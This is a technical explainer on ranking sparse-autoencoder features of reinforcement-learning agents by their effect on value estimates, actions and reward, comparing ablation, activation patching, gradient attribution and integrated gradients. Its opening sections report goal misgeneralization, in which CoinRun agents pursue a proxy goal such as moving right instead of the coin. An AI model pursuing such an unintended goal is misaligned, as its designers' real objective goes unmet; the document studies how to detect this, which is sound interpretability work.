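# Ranking dictionary features by their effect on value estimates, rewards and actions

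## What is being ranked, and why is a ranking needed?

Feature ranking is a step in interpretability research, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A researcher splits a network's internal activity into many components called features, scores each one by its relation to some quantity of interest, and inspects those with the highest scores first. When the network is an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), the researcher often wants to know what the agent has learned to pursue.

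An agent can pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent in a new environment still acts capably but earns little reward, apparently because it is optimizing something other than the training reward. An agent that gets stuck or dies in the new environment has a different problem, because it has lost its skills. Goal misgeneralization also differs from the failure caused by a badly written reward, in which the agent scores well on the reward but behaves in a way nobody intended.

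The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, dodges obstacles and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Moving right had worked as well as going for the coin on every training level, and it seems to have been easier to learn. Moving right was a proxy goal, which is something an agent pursues because it accompanied the rewarded outcome in training.

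Langosco and colleagues give two preconditions for the failure. The training environment must be varied enough to teach skills that work in other environments, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training but not later. Both are common in real tasks. They expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to detect than the intended objective or that occur more often. In another of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests and trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On later levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

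Behavior alone may not be enough to identify the proxy. Running to the end of a CoinRun level fits both "move right" and "go to the tall wall". In principle, one can compute a probability for every possible objective from the paths an agent takes, but Langosco and colleagues did this only in a small grid world and note that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger ones. This is why researchers are interested in looking inside the network.

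### What the agent computes

At each step an agent observes a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. The return is the sum of rewards from that step on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a CoinRun agent with $\gamma = 0.999$, so the reward for a coin 100 steps away counted at about 90% of its full value.

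Many agents, theirs included, have two output parts. The actor produces a raw score for every available action, the action logit $\ell_a$, and a softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\ell_a}}{\sum_b e^{\ell_b}}$$

The critic, or value head, produces one number $V(s)$, an estimate of the return from the current state. Training brings the two together through the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's average behavior in that state. Since nobody can observe the advantage directly, the algorithm estimates it. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook-length overview, gives the simplest estimate, the temporal-difference (TD) error:

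$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the agent jumps, receives no reward, and its value estimate rises from 8 to 8.5. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the TD error is about 0.49. Because the error is positive, the training update makes the jump more probable in similar states. Training also uses the error to raise the critic's original estimate of 8, which was too low.

The value estimate $V(s)$ is therefore used to train the actor, but it is not used after training. The agent then samples each action from the actor's probabilities, so deleting the value head would not change how it plays. A feature can thus have a large effect on the value estimate and no effect on play. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and critic of their CoinRun agent had even learned different proxies.

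How far the two parts share features depends on the architecture. The network of Hilton and colleagues has one common body and a final layer of ten units, one for the value estimate and nine for the action logits, so a feature in the body can affect both. Other agents have two separate networks, and there a feature of the critic's network has no effect on the action logits. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) measured how separation changes the information in the activations, using agents trained on Procgen, the suite of games that includes CoinRun. The separate actor's activations carried 23% more information than a shared network's about which action the agent had just taken, and the separate critic's carried 48% less. Information about future return was higher in both, by 37% in the actor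 and 41% in the critic. A network that never outputs a value estimate can evidently still contain features that track value.

### From activations to features

Each layer of a network turns an input into an activation vector $h$, a list of $d$ numbers called coordinates. Coordinates seldom correspond to single quantities, so ranking them one by one, though simple, would not rank the quantities themselves. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that a robot policy represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes parts of many quantities, and a single quantity, such as the gripper action, spreads over several coordinates.

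A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. Researchers train it on recorded activations and leave the agent as it is. In the standard form, which *SAEPO* (2026) sets out, an encoder converts $h$ into $n$ feature activations $f$, and a decoder rebuilds the original vector from them:

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} f + b$$

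Here $n$ is usually much larger than $d$, $b$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ is a function that leaves most entries of $f$ at zero. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity:

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

$S(f)$ is commonly the sum of the absolute activations, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active on each input. Some SAEs instead fix the number of active features. The SAE in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), also for a robot policy, has 2,048 features and keeps only the 64 strongest at any moment.

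Writing $w_i$ for column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ gives a decomposition of the activation vector:

$$h = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\, w_i + e$$

Each feature is a direction $w_i$ with an activation strength $f_i$ that varies with the input. The set of directions is the dictionary for that layer, and $e$ is the part of $h$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct. A ranking orders only the feature terms in the sum, so it omits anything in $e$, even if the agent's behavior depends heavily on it.

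The sum has many terms even for a toy agent. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a six-layer transformer that plays a sorting game, in which it must work out from accepted and rejected moves which bucket each shape belongs in. Its activation vectors have 256 numbers, but the dictionary probably has at least about 8,720 features, since they describe a feature with that number. To interpret that feature, they collected the 64 decisions on which it was most active, all of which were successful moves of squares into bucket 2. Doing this for 8,720 features would take more than 700 hours at five minutes each.

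Tan and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from eight known concepts (four shapes and four buckets) and looking for features that were active when a given concept was present. This requires the researcher to list the concepts beforehand, which someone looking for an unknown goal usually can't do. Their SAE's loss also included a term for predicting the agent's action logits, which biases the dictionary toward features relevant to behavior before any ranking begins.

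### Three targets

Scoring features requires choosing a target, which is the number to score them against. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separates three things one may want to explain about an agent: its actions, the rewards it receives, and an estimate of the rewards it will receive.

Their example is a self-driving car that reads road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, but the left road also leads to the destination and is just as long. Each action subtracts 1 point and arrival adds 10. Suppose the car follows the arrow and ignores the distance. Hiding the arrow lowers the probability of a right turn from 1 to 0.5, so the arrow affects the car's behavior, but it doesn't affect the return, which is 8 points either way. At the second junction, a wrong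 turn lowers the return, and hiding the arrow reduces the expected return from 9 points to 4. The distance never affects this car's route, but it helps to predict the return, which should be higher from 2 miles away than from 10.

Beechey and colleagues score the inputs an agent observes, but their separation of what the agent does, predicts and receives also applies to dictionary features. The target for actions is usually the difference between two action logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The target for the critic's prediction is $V(s)$. The target for what the agent receives is the reward or the return, but the game computes the reward outside the network, so there is normally no gradient from a feature to the reward. A researcher can instead switch a feature off for whole episodes and compare returns, which takes many episodes per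 feature. Correlating recorded activations with recorded reward takes less computation.

### The family of scores

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) point out in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that researchers mostly discover features by how activations vary with a behavior, but then use them through interventions, such as switching a feature off. Some of the scores below measure how activations vary with a behavior, and others measure the effect of an intervention.

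| Score | Target | What the researcher computes | Cost | Intervenes on the network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Value estimate or logit difference | Change in the target when the feature's activation becomes zero or an average | One forward pass per feature and input | Yes |
| Activation patching | Value estimate or logit difference | Change in the target when the feature takes its activation from another, chosen input | One forward pass per feature and pair of inputs | Yes |
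| Gradient attribution | Value estimate or logit difference | The target's gradient times the change in activation that an ablation or patch would make | One backward pass per input, for all features together | No, it estimates the effect of an intervention |
| Integrated gradients | Value estimate or logit difference | As above, with the gradient averaged along a path from a baseline activation | Several backward passes per input, for all features together | Only to take gradients along the path |
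| Correlation with reward | Reward or return | Correlation between activation and reward over recorded play | Almost nothing per feature once the recordings exist | No |

Gradient attribution is appealing in large part because it takes less computation than ablation. With 2,048 features and 1,000 game states, ablating every feature in every state takes about two million forward passes, while gradient attribution takes 1,000 backward passes. Setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, so if only 64 features are active in each state, ablating by zeroing takes only 64,000 passes. Replacing activations with their averages generally requires testing inactive features too, because a feature that is inactive in one state usually has an average above zero.

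### What a high rank establishes

A high rank by ablation or patching shows that the feature affects the chosen number, on the chosen inputs, under the chosen replacement. A high rank by gradient attribution predicts that effect, and a high rank by correlation with reward shows only that the feature tends to be active when reward arrives. Ablation can test whether features chosen in different ways matter to a network. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes such a test. It compares features picked by a probe (a simple classifier trained to read information off the activations) with features picked by gradient sensitivity, and uses random feature sets of the same size as a control.

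A high rank does not show that a feature represents a goal. In CoinRun, a feature that detects buzzsaws may sharply lower the value estimate and change the next action, and so deserve a high rank, but buzzsaws are obstacles to whatever the agent pursues. A feature that detects the end wall is harder to judge. It could raise the value estimate because the network treats the wall itself as the goal, or because the wall was a reliable sign that the coin was near, and both cases can produce the same score on the training levels. Guo and colleagues similarly caution that their gradient score estimates a feature's effect under one intervention, and that whether the feature is the sole mechanism behind a behavior, or necessary or sufficient for it, is a broader question. A ranking can at most supply candidate goal features, to be tested on changed levels where the rewarded object is separated from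 the things that usually appear with it.

No published study appears to have run all these rankings on the SAE features of an agent whose proxy goal is known. Hilton and colleagues attribute a CoinRun agent's value estimate to internal features, but those features come from non-negative matrix factorization, a simpler method that reduces a layer to a handful of components. Langosco and colleagues study agents with known proxy goals but do not use a dictionary. Tan and colleagues apply an SAE to an actor-critic agent and match its features to concepts, but do not measure the features' effect on value or reward. Guo and colleagues compare scores directly, but they use four language models and target the log-probability of an answer. A language model picks its next word from logits much as an actor picks its next action, so those results are more relevant to rankings by action than to rankings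 by value estimate, which had no counterpart in the experiment.

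## How do ablation and patching measure a feature's effect?

Suppose a CoinRun agent has a feature that is active when the end wall is in view, and a researcher wants to know its effect on the value estimate. The researcher lets the agent play, stores some observations, and runs one through the network up to the SAE's layer. The encoder turns the activation vector $h$ into feature activations, and the wall feature's activation is, say, 3. The researcher changes the 3 to 0, keeps the other activations the same, decodes the edited list into a vector, and adds $e$, the part of $h$ that the SAE did not reconstruct. The remaining layers then run on the result. If the value estimate was 8.0 on the normal run and is 6.8 on the edited one, the effect of the ablation on this observation is −1.2. The minus sign means the feature had been raising the estimate. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts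 and Functions* (2026) follows the same steps with language models.

Because the decoder is linear, everything except the edited feature cancels. With $c$ for the replacement activation and $m$ for the target, the edited vector and the effect on observation $s$ are:

$$\tilde h = h + (c - f_i)\,w_i, \qquad \Delta_i(s) = m(\tilde h) - m(h)$$

With $c = 0$ the edit just subtracts $f_i w_i$ from $h$, which is how *Decodability is Not Causality* carries it out.

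Without $e$, the measured change would combine the effect of removing the feature with the effect of removing everything the SAE missed. The second effect can be large. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and the errors held 1–15% of the variance in its activations. Deleting the errors from the residual stream (the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to) severely disrupted the model. But if the SAE captures only half of the wall signal, keeping $e$ leaves the other half in place, and the ablation understates how much the wall matters. Marks and colleagues therefore score the error term separately, which gives an idea of how much of the effect lies outside the dictionary.

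### Choosing the replacement

The formula leaves $c$ open, and each common choice answers a different question.

| Method | Replacement $c$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | $0$ | What changes if the feature is absent? |
| Mean-ablation | $\bar f_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n f_i(s_n)$ | What changes if the feature has its usual activation instead of this one? |
| Resampling | $f_i(s')$, with $s'$ drawn at random | How much does the target depend on the activation belonging to this observation? |
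| Patching from a paired input | $f_i(s^*)$, with $s^*$ chosen by the researcher | How much of the difference between $s$ and $s^*$ passes through this feature? |

The choice between zero-ablation and mean-ablation can alone change the ranking. Suppose feature A has an activation of 5 on every observation, and each unit adds 0.4 to the value estimate. Feature B has an activation of 2 on half of the observations and 0 on the rest, and each unit adds 1. Zero-ablating A changes the estimate by 2 on every observation, while zero-ablating B changes it by 2 on half of them, for an average of 1, so A ranks first. Mean-ablating A changes nothing because its activation always equals its mean. Mean-ablating B shifts its activation from 0 or 2 to 1, which changes the estimate by 1 on every observation, so B ranks first. A researcher studying what the agent pursues would probably prefer the second ranking,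 since a feature that never varies can't be used to distinguish one situation from another.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why replacements disagree. Replacing an activation deletes information about the input, but it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The network may treat the input as a different one, or receive a combination of signals that it never met in training. They propose choosing the constant that damages the network's output least, so that as little spoofing as possible remains. (If the target depends linearly on the feature and the damage is squared error, that constant is the mean.)

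They compared the methods on GPT-2-small, another small language model. The model reads a sentence that mentions John and Mary, in which John gives something away, and has to name Mary as the recipient. For the median component, the optimal constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero-ablation and 33.0% as much as mean-ablation. They also ranked the components by patching from sentences with different names, and compared this ranking with the one from each other method. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero-ablation, 0.825 for mean-ablation, 0.828 for resampling and 0.907 for the optimal constant. The components were whole attention heads and blocks of neurons, which are rarely at zero. Most SAE features are at zero on most inputs, so zero-ablation is probably less disruptive for them, except for features like A.

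Patching from a paired input is the most selective method. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes a sentence about the location of the Colosseum. Patching from a sentence about the Louvre finds the components that handle the landmark, and patching from an Italian version finds those that handle the language. For a CoinRun agent, the researcher could draw the same level with and without the coin. Any feature with the same activation in both drawings scores exactly zero. This still leaves many candidates in a large model. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), between about 10,700 and 31,100 features per example across the layers of a language model differed between the two inputs.

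The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Suppose the value estimate is high whenever the agent detects a coin or a wall. On an observation with both, patching in the coin feature's activation from a drawing without the coin changes nothing, because the wall keeps the estimate high. Patching the coin feature's normal activation into an observation with neither object raises the estimate. If the estimate is instead high only when both are present, removing either one lowers it, and adding one alone does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat removing an activation as a test of whether it is necessary, and adding it as a test of whether it is sufficient. If an agent has a goal and a proxy that each suffice to raise its value estimate, the necessity test would detect neither.

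### From many effects to one score

Each observation gives one effect per feature, and a ranking needs one number. Four common choices are:

$$\text{signed mean} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_s \Delta_i(s), \qquad \text{mean absolute effect} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_s |\Delta_i(s)|$$

$$\text{maximum} = \max_s |\Delta_i(s)|, \qquad \text{group difference} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{s \in P}\Delta_i(s) - \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{s \in Q}\Delta_i(s)$$

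$P$ and $Q$ are two groups of observations, such as those with and without a coin on screen.

Signed effects can cancel when they are averaged. Suppose a feature for falling raises the value estimate by 2 when there is a coin below and lowers it by 2 when there is a buzzsaw below. If the two cases are equally common, the feature's signed mean effect is 0 and its mean absolute effect is 2. The mean effects in the two cases differ by 4, so the feature ranks at the top if the researcher thought to compare them. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, which allows this cancellation. For its gradient estimates, it takes absolute values before averaging, to reduce the risk that opposite effects wrongly shrink a score.

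With mean-ablation, the signed mean can miss a feature's effect entirely. If each unit of a feature always changes the target by the same amount $g$, the signed mean is the average of $g(\bar f_i - f_i)$, which is zero however large $g$ is. The score can be nonzero only if the network's sensitivity to the feature varies. Guo and colleagues derive a related first-order split for zero-ablation, in which one part depends on the feature's average activation and the other on whether the feature is active when the output is sensitive to it. The second part can be larger for rarely active features.

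Averaging over all observations gives rare features a low rank even when their effects don't cancel out. For example, if a feature is active on 5 of 1,000 observations, just before the agent touches the coin, and ablating it changes the value estimate by 4 each time, its mean absolute effect is 0.02. A background feature that changes the estimate by 0.05 on every observation ranks above it. Ranking by maximum effect puts the rare feature first, at 4 against 0.05, but the maximum depends on a single observation, so one strange frame can give a useless feature a high rank. Averaging only over the observations where a feature is active also gives 4 and is less fragile, but it ignores whether the feature was active once or hundreds of times. It makes sense to compute several of these scores, since they all come from the same forward passes.

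### Redundancy and compensation

Ablation measures the effect of removing a feature while the rest of the network stays in place. If two features supply the same information and either is enough, ablating one changes little, and both rank low. The SAE can also divide one concept among several features, each with a fraction of the effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes a test of how much an ablation's effect depends on the dictionary. It ablates a feature of an image encoder, then ablates the best match in a second SAE trained from a different random seed, and compares the changes in the output. A match barely passes if it changes the output in the same direction but by half as much. The test also tries replacements built from several features, because one feature in the first dictionary may correspond to several in the second.

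Ablating features together avoids some of this, but removing several active features may do damage regardless of what they represent. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* therefore compares each chosen set with random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly their features are active. The chosen sets lowered task accuracy by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, depending on the task and the type of SAE. In the case with the 4.3-point drop, which used five features, the random sets lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, so a good part of the drop was not specific to the chosen features.

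Later layers may also compensate for an ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in GPT-2-small on the same naming task. Ablating three attention heads that help to write the correct name reduced its lead over the wrong name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the three heads and the backups together reduced the lead by 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects. Compensation can be partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement of about 70%, which would lower a main component's rank but usually leave its effect visible. Backup components are harder to find because they have little effect until another component fails.

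Gong and colleagues look for them by ablating every candidate twice, once in the intact network and once after removing a known set $S$:

$$\text{score}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ ablated after } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ ablated alone})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the output caused by ablating candidate $u$. A backup's effect grows when $S$ is removed. This score placed a random backup above a random other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 60.3% for ordinary ablation. The figure fell to about 40% when other sets of three heads that did similar damage were removed, so the method depends on having found the right main components first. The same procedure would work for SAE features, by ablating the top feature, repeating the ranking and noting which features have risen. Experiments on attention heads can't show how much a small game-playing network compensates.

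### Edits outside the network's normal range

Mean-ablation set feature B to 1, although its activation is only ever 0 or 2. Such an edit can produce an effect that doesn't reflect normal operation. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) built a small network that sorts inputs into two classes, then shifted the activations of one class by the average difference between the classes. The network's decision changed, as expected if the shift had altered the class signal. But in one of the two cases, the whole change came from a unit that was inactive on every natural input. They call this a hidden pathway. When they moved the edited activations back into the normal range, the decision no longer changed.

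Not every unusual activation is a problem. Grant and colleagues consider an edit harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore the unusual part, though an edit that is harmless in one context can change behavior in another. They recommend reporting how far edits stray and testing them in several contexts. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, automates a version of this check. It fits a mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to normal activations and computes the distance of each patched activation $a$:

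$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

By default, it flags distances above 2 and treats a flagged patch as harmful if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the inputs. The distance threshold needs adjusting for large layers because, if activations are roughly normally distributed, an ordinary vector of 256 numbers has a distance of about 16.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a particularly misleading case, the subspace-patching illusion. Their toy network copies its input $x$ to three hidden units as $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The output ignores the first unit, and the second is always 0, so only the third affects the result. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which leaves the third unit unchanged, turns the hidden units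 from $(1,0,1)$ into $(3,2,1)$. The output becomes 5, as it would if the network stored $x$ along that direction. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from the first unit and writes it into the second, which the network doesn't normally use.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2-small. Patching one direction in a block of neurons reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero, the reduction was 13.5%. Patching the entire block strengthened the preference by 8%. By contrast, a direction in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect under the same tests.

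In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test also rejects correct answers. They applied it to the toy network's third unit, which actually produces the output. Removing the part that the output weights ignore left only 20% of the effect, so the patch moved the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. They regard the supposed illusions as ordinary facts about the geometry of activations, and add that the GPT-2 patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters, because several components usually contribute to an answer.

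The objection does show that we can't dismiss a direction just because it loses most of its effect under this test. The result for the entire block is stronger evidence, but it is informative only where signals can bypass the block. In the toy network everything passes through the hidden layer, so patching the whole layer gives 5 and is uninformative. The misleading patch is distinguishable there because it activates a unit that is otherwise always 0. This distinction assumes that individual units are the right parts to look at, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the misleading direction looks like the genuine one in a rotated description of the toy network.

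SAE features are less prone to this problem than the GPT-2 direction, which came from a search for the largest patching effect. But they can still have it, because the encoder may read a feature from one direction while the decoder writes it along another. Ranking thousands of features by patching effect then favors any that happen to work this way.

### The number of forward passes

Ablating 10,000 features one at a time on 1,000 observations takes 10 million edited forward passes, plus 1,000 normal ones. If the actor and critic share a body, each pass gives both the value estimate and the action logits, so ranking by both takes no more passes than ranking by one. The edited passes can also start from the SAE's layer. At 10,000 passes a second, the whole ranking would take about 17 minutes, which is practical for a small agent.

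The number of edited passes depends on the value that replaces a feature's activation. With 64 active features per observation, zero-ablation still needs only 64,000 passes, as with the smaller dictionary. Patching 1,000 pairs of observations needs at most 128,000, because no more than 128 features can differ within a pair. Resampling from ten random observations each time needs at most ten times as many, or 1.28 million. Mean-ablation needs the full 10 million, because it changes inactive features too. Testing all pairs of features for redundancy with mean-ablation would take about 50 billion passes, or 58 days at the same speed.

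Exhaustive patching is much less practical for large language models. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in Chinchilla 70B for a single 1,024-token prompt. They instead rank the components by a gradient estimate and patch only those near the top. Patching removes false positives, but they never test a component whose estimate is wrongly near zero.

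## How well do gradients stand in for ablations?

A gradient estimate replaces each edited forward pass with a straight-line prediction. If changing feature $i$ from $f_i$ to $c$ is a small edit, the target changes by roughly the size of the edit times the target's slope in that direction. This first-order Taylor approximation is gradient attribution, or attribution patching:

$$\hat\Delta_i = (c - f_i)\,q_i, \qquad q_i = \nabla_h m \cdot w_i$$

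The gradient $\nabla_h m$ gives the target's rate of change with respect to each coordinate of the activation vector. By the chain rule, its dot product with the decoder direction $w_i$ is the target's slope along that direction, which we call the feature's sensitivity, $q_i$. The wall feature in the earlier example had an activation of 3 and an exact ablation effect of −1.2. If its sensitivity is 0.35, the gradient estimate of that effect is −3 × 0.35 = −1.05.

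One backward pass from the target produces the gradient, and multiplying it by the decoder matrix gives the target's sensitivity to every feature in the layer. The network never has to run with the SAE inserted. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025), a study of language models, runs a forward and backward pass to collect activations and gradients, then encodes the activations and scores the features. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes a search over nearly 600,000 features in which exact ablation needs one forward pass per feature, while the gradient estimate needs two forward passes and one backward pass in total. The same passes work for both zero-ablation and mean-ablation, because only the multiplier $c - f_i$ differs.

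Unlike with ablation, ranking by several targets costs extra: a backward pass starts from a single number, so each target needs its own.

The target must also have a nonzero gradient at the unedited run. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that KL divergence, a measure of how far the edited output probabilities are from the original ones, has zero gradient there. It is zero without an edit and can never be negative, so the unedited run is at a minimum. Every feature would therefore score zero. A difference between two action logits avoids this problem.

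### Sensitivity and contribution

For zero-ablation, the estimate is $-f_i q_i$, so its size is the gradient times the activation. This measures what the feature contributed on this observation. A researcher could also rank features by $q_i$ alone, which predicts how the target would change if a feature's activation increased, whether or not the feature is active now. On an observation without a coin, a coin feature contributes nothing, but it could still have the largest gradient in the dictionary.

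Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, found that in an image model, ranking features by activation times sensitivity can give a very different order from ranking them by sensitivity alone. The model represents an image as a set of patches and a summary of the whole image. Using photographs of birds, they trained one SAE on the patches and another on the summary. To score each patch feature's effect on the activation of one summary feature, they multiplied the patch feature's activation by its sensitivity, took the absolute value, and added up the results over the patches with the largest gradients. One patch feature ranked second by this score but 146th by sensitivity alone. Its average sensitivity was 0.004, a quarter of the top feature's, but its average activation was 239, while the next six features all had activations below 80.

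Ranking by sensitivity alone mostly selected features that were absent from the image. Of 128 features chosen this way, 96% were inactive in all the selected patches, so sensitivity alone is a poor guide to what the network used on a given input. It is more useful for finding features that would matter if they were active, as Kramár and colleagues suggest for gradients on SAE features. Such features may also be useful to someone looking for an agent's goal, since the agent may pursue an object that is not on screen in the recorded observations. Multiplying a feature's sensitivity by its typical activation when active roughly estimates the effect of patching it in.

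Gradient times activation also shares zero-ablation's bias toward features that are always active. Multiplying the gradient by $\bar f_i - f_i$ instead gives the mean-ablation estimate and removes this bias without extra computation.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

Linear predictions are wrong where the target is nonlinear. Suppose the value estimate depends on a coin feature's activation $f$ as $4 + 2\min(f, 2)$, which rises until $f$ reaches 2 and then stays flat. At an activation of 3, the value estimate is 8 and its slope is 0. Gradient attribution therefore gives the feature a score of 0, although ablating it lowers the value estimate by 4, a failure called saturation.

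A bend in the other direction inflates the score. If the value estimate is $4 + 2\max(f - 2, 0)$, then at an activation of 3 the estimate is 6 and its slope is 2. The predicted effect of ablation is −6, but the real effect is −2, because the feature has no effect on the estimate below an activation of 2.

Saturation is common wherever a network uses a softmax. For example, if an actor chooses between two actions and gives one of them a probability of 99.9%, the slope of that probability with respect to the logit difference is only about 0.001. Using the logit difference as the target avoids this problem, but transformers also contain softmaxes in their attention layers, which set how much each position reads from the others. Kramár and colleagues found that many important components there received low estimates. Their correction recomputes the attention weights exactly after a patch and uses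 the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all the attention components together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, is a more general remedy. It averages the slope over the whole path from the actual activation vector $h$ to the edited one $h'$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (c_i - f_i)\int_0^1 q_i\big(h + t(h' - h)\big)\,dt$$

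In the saturated example, the slope is 0 for the first third of the path and 2 for the rest, so the average is 4/3. Multiplying by −3 gives the exact effect, −4. In practice, researchers average over a few points. Marks and colleagues used ten, which would give −4.2 here. *SAGE* (2024), a framework for evaluating SAEs, also describes integrated gradients as a remedy for gradients that vanish at the starting point.

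The method has a property called completeness, meaning that the scores of everything that moves along the path add up to the total change in the target. How this affects a ranking depends on what moves, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) distinguishes two versions. If only one component moves, its score equals its exact patching effect, given enough points. But ten points take ten backward passes per component, while exact patching takes one forward pass, so this version takes more compute than the exact patching it is supposed to replace. The paper estimates about 25 GPU-days per task for the attention heads of an 8-billion-parameter model. If all components move together, ten backward passes per input are enough to score all of them, but each score then includes interactions with the other components.

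Those interactions can be useful. Suppose the value estimate is $4 + 4\min(f_{\text{coin}} + f_{\text{wall}}, 1)$ and both features have an activation of 1. Ablating either one changes nothing, because the other keeps the estimate at 8, and both gradients are zero. If both features move to zero together, the gradient for each is 0 for the first half of the path and 4 for the second half. Each feature gets a score of −2, and the two scores add up to −4, the effect of removing both. Moving all features together can therefore reveal a goal and a proxy that each suffice to raise the value estimate, which exact ablation of single features can't do. However, the −2 is not the effect of ablating either feature or both, and it depends on the chosen baseline. Hilton and colleagues used integrated gradients on their CoinRun agent, so their ranking method does more than approximate ablation with less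 compute.

### Cancellation

The second classic failure occurs when a feature affects the target along several paths with opposite effects. Suppose ablating a feature lowers the value estimate by 5 along one path and raises it by 4 along another, for a total effect of −1. If the gradient estimate is correct for the first path but 25% too large for the second, the estimated effects cancel and the feature appears to have no effect.

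Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer, computes the estimates, repeats this for every layer, and averages the absolute values. Blocking the layer that carries the second path leaves the −5 from the first. The method takes one backward pass per layer. In Pythia-12B, a language model, the estimates improved most for three neurons. Two of these had direct effects on the output that were 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as one would expect from cancellation.

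GradDrop and the attention correction together make up AtP\*. Cancellation tends to depend on the input, so GradDrop helps less when a researcher averages over many inputs. In that case, Kramár and colleagues recommend the plain estimate for neurons. GradDrop also needs connections that skip layers. In an agent without them, every path from the SAE to the output passes through each later layer, so blocking any one layer would remove the entire gradient.

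### Measured accuracy

In an early comparison with exact effects, Syed and colleagues used gradients to estimate the effects of connections between components in a small language model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, so the estimates were roughly twice as large as they should have been. When the researchers gradually moved the worst outliers' activations toward their replacements, the target leveled off, much as it does in the inflated example above. Despite these errors in size, on two of three tasks, ranking connections by the estimates was better than an established search based on exact patching at recovering the connections that earlier researchers had identified.

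The estimates are much better for SAE features. Zhang and Wang scored about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2-small on the task of naming the recipient of a gift, and their estimates correlated with exact patching effects at 0.9999 in one layer and 0.9996 in the other. Guo and colleagues found that gradients predicted the sign of 91–97% of nonzero single-feature ablation effects in language models. Marks and colleagues found the estimates accurate for most SAE features in Pythia-70M, but too low in the first layer's block of neurons and in the early residual stream. Integrated gradients considerably improved the estimates in those places.

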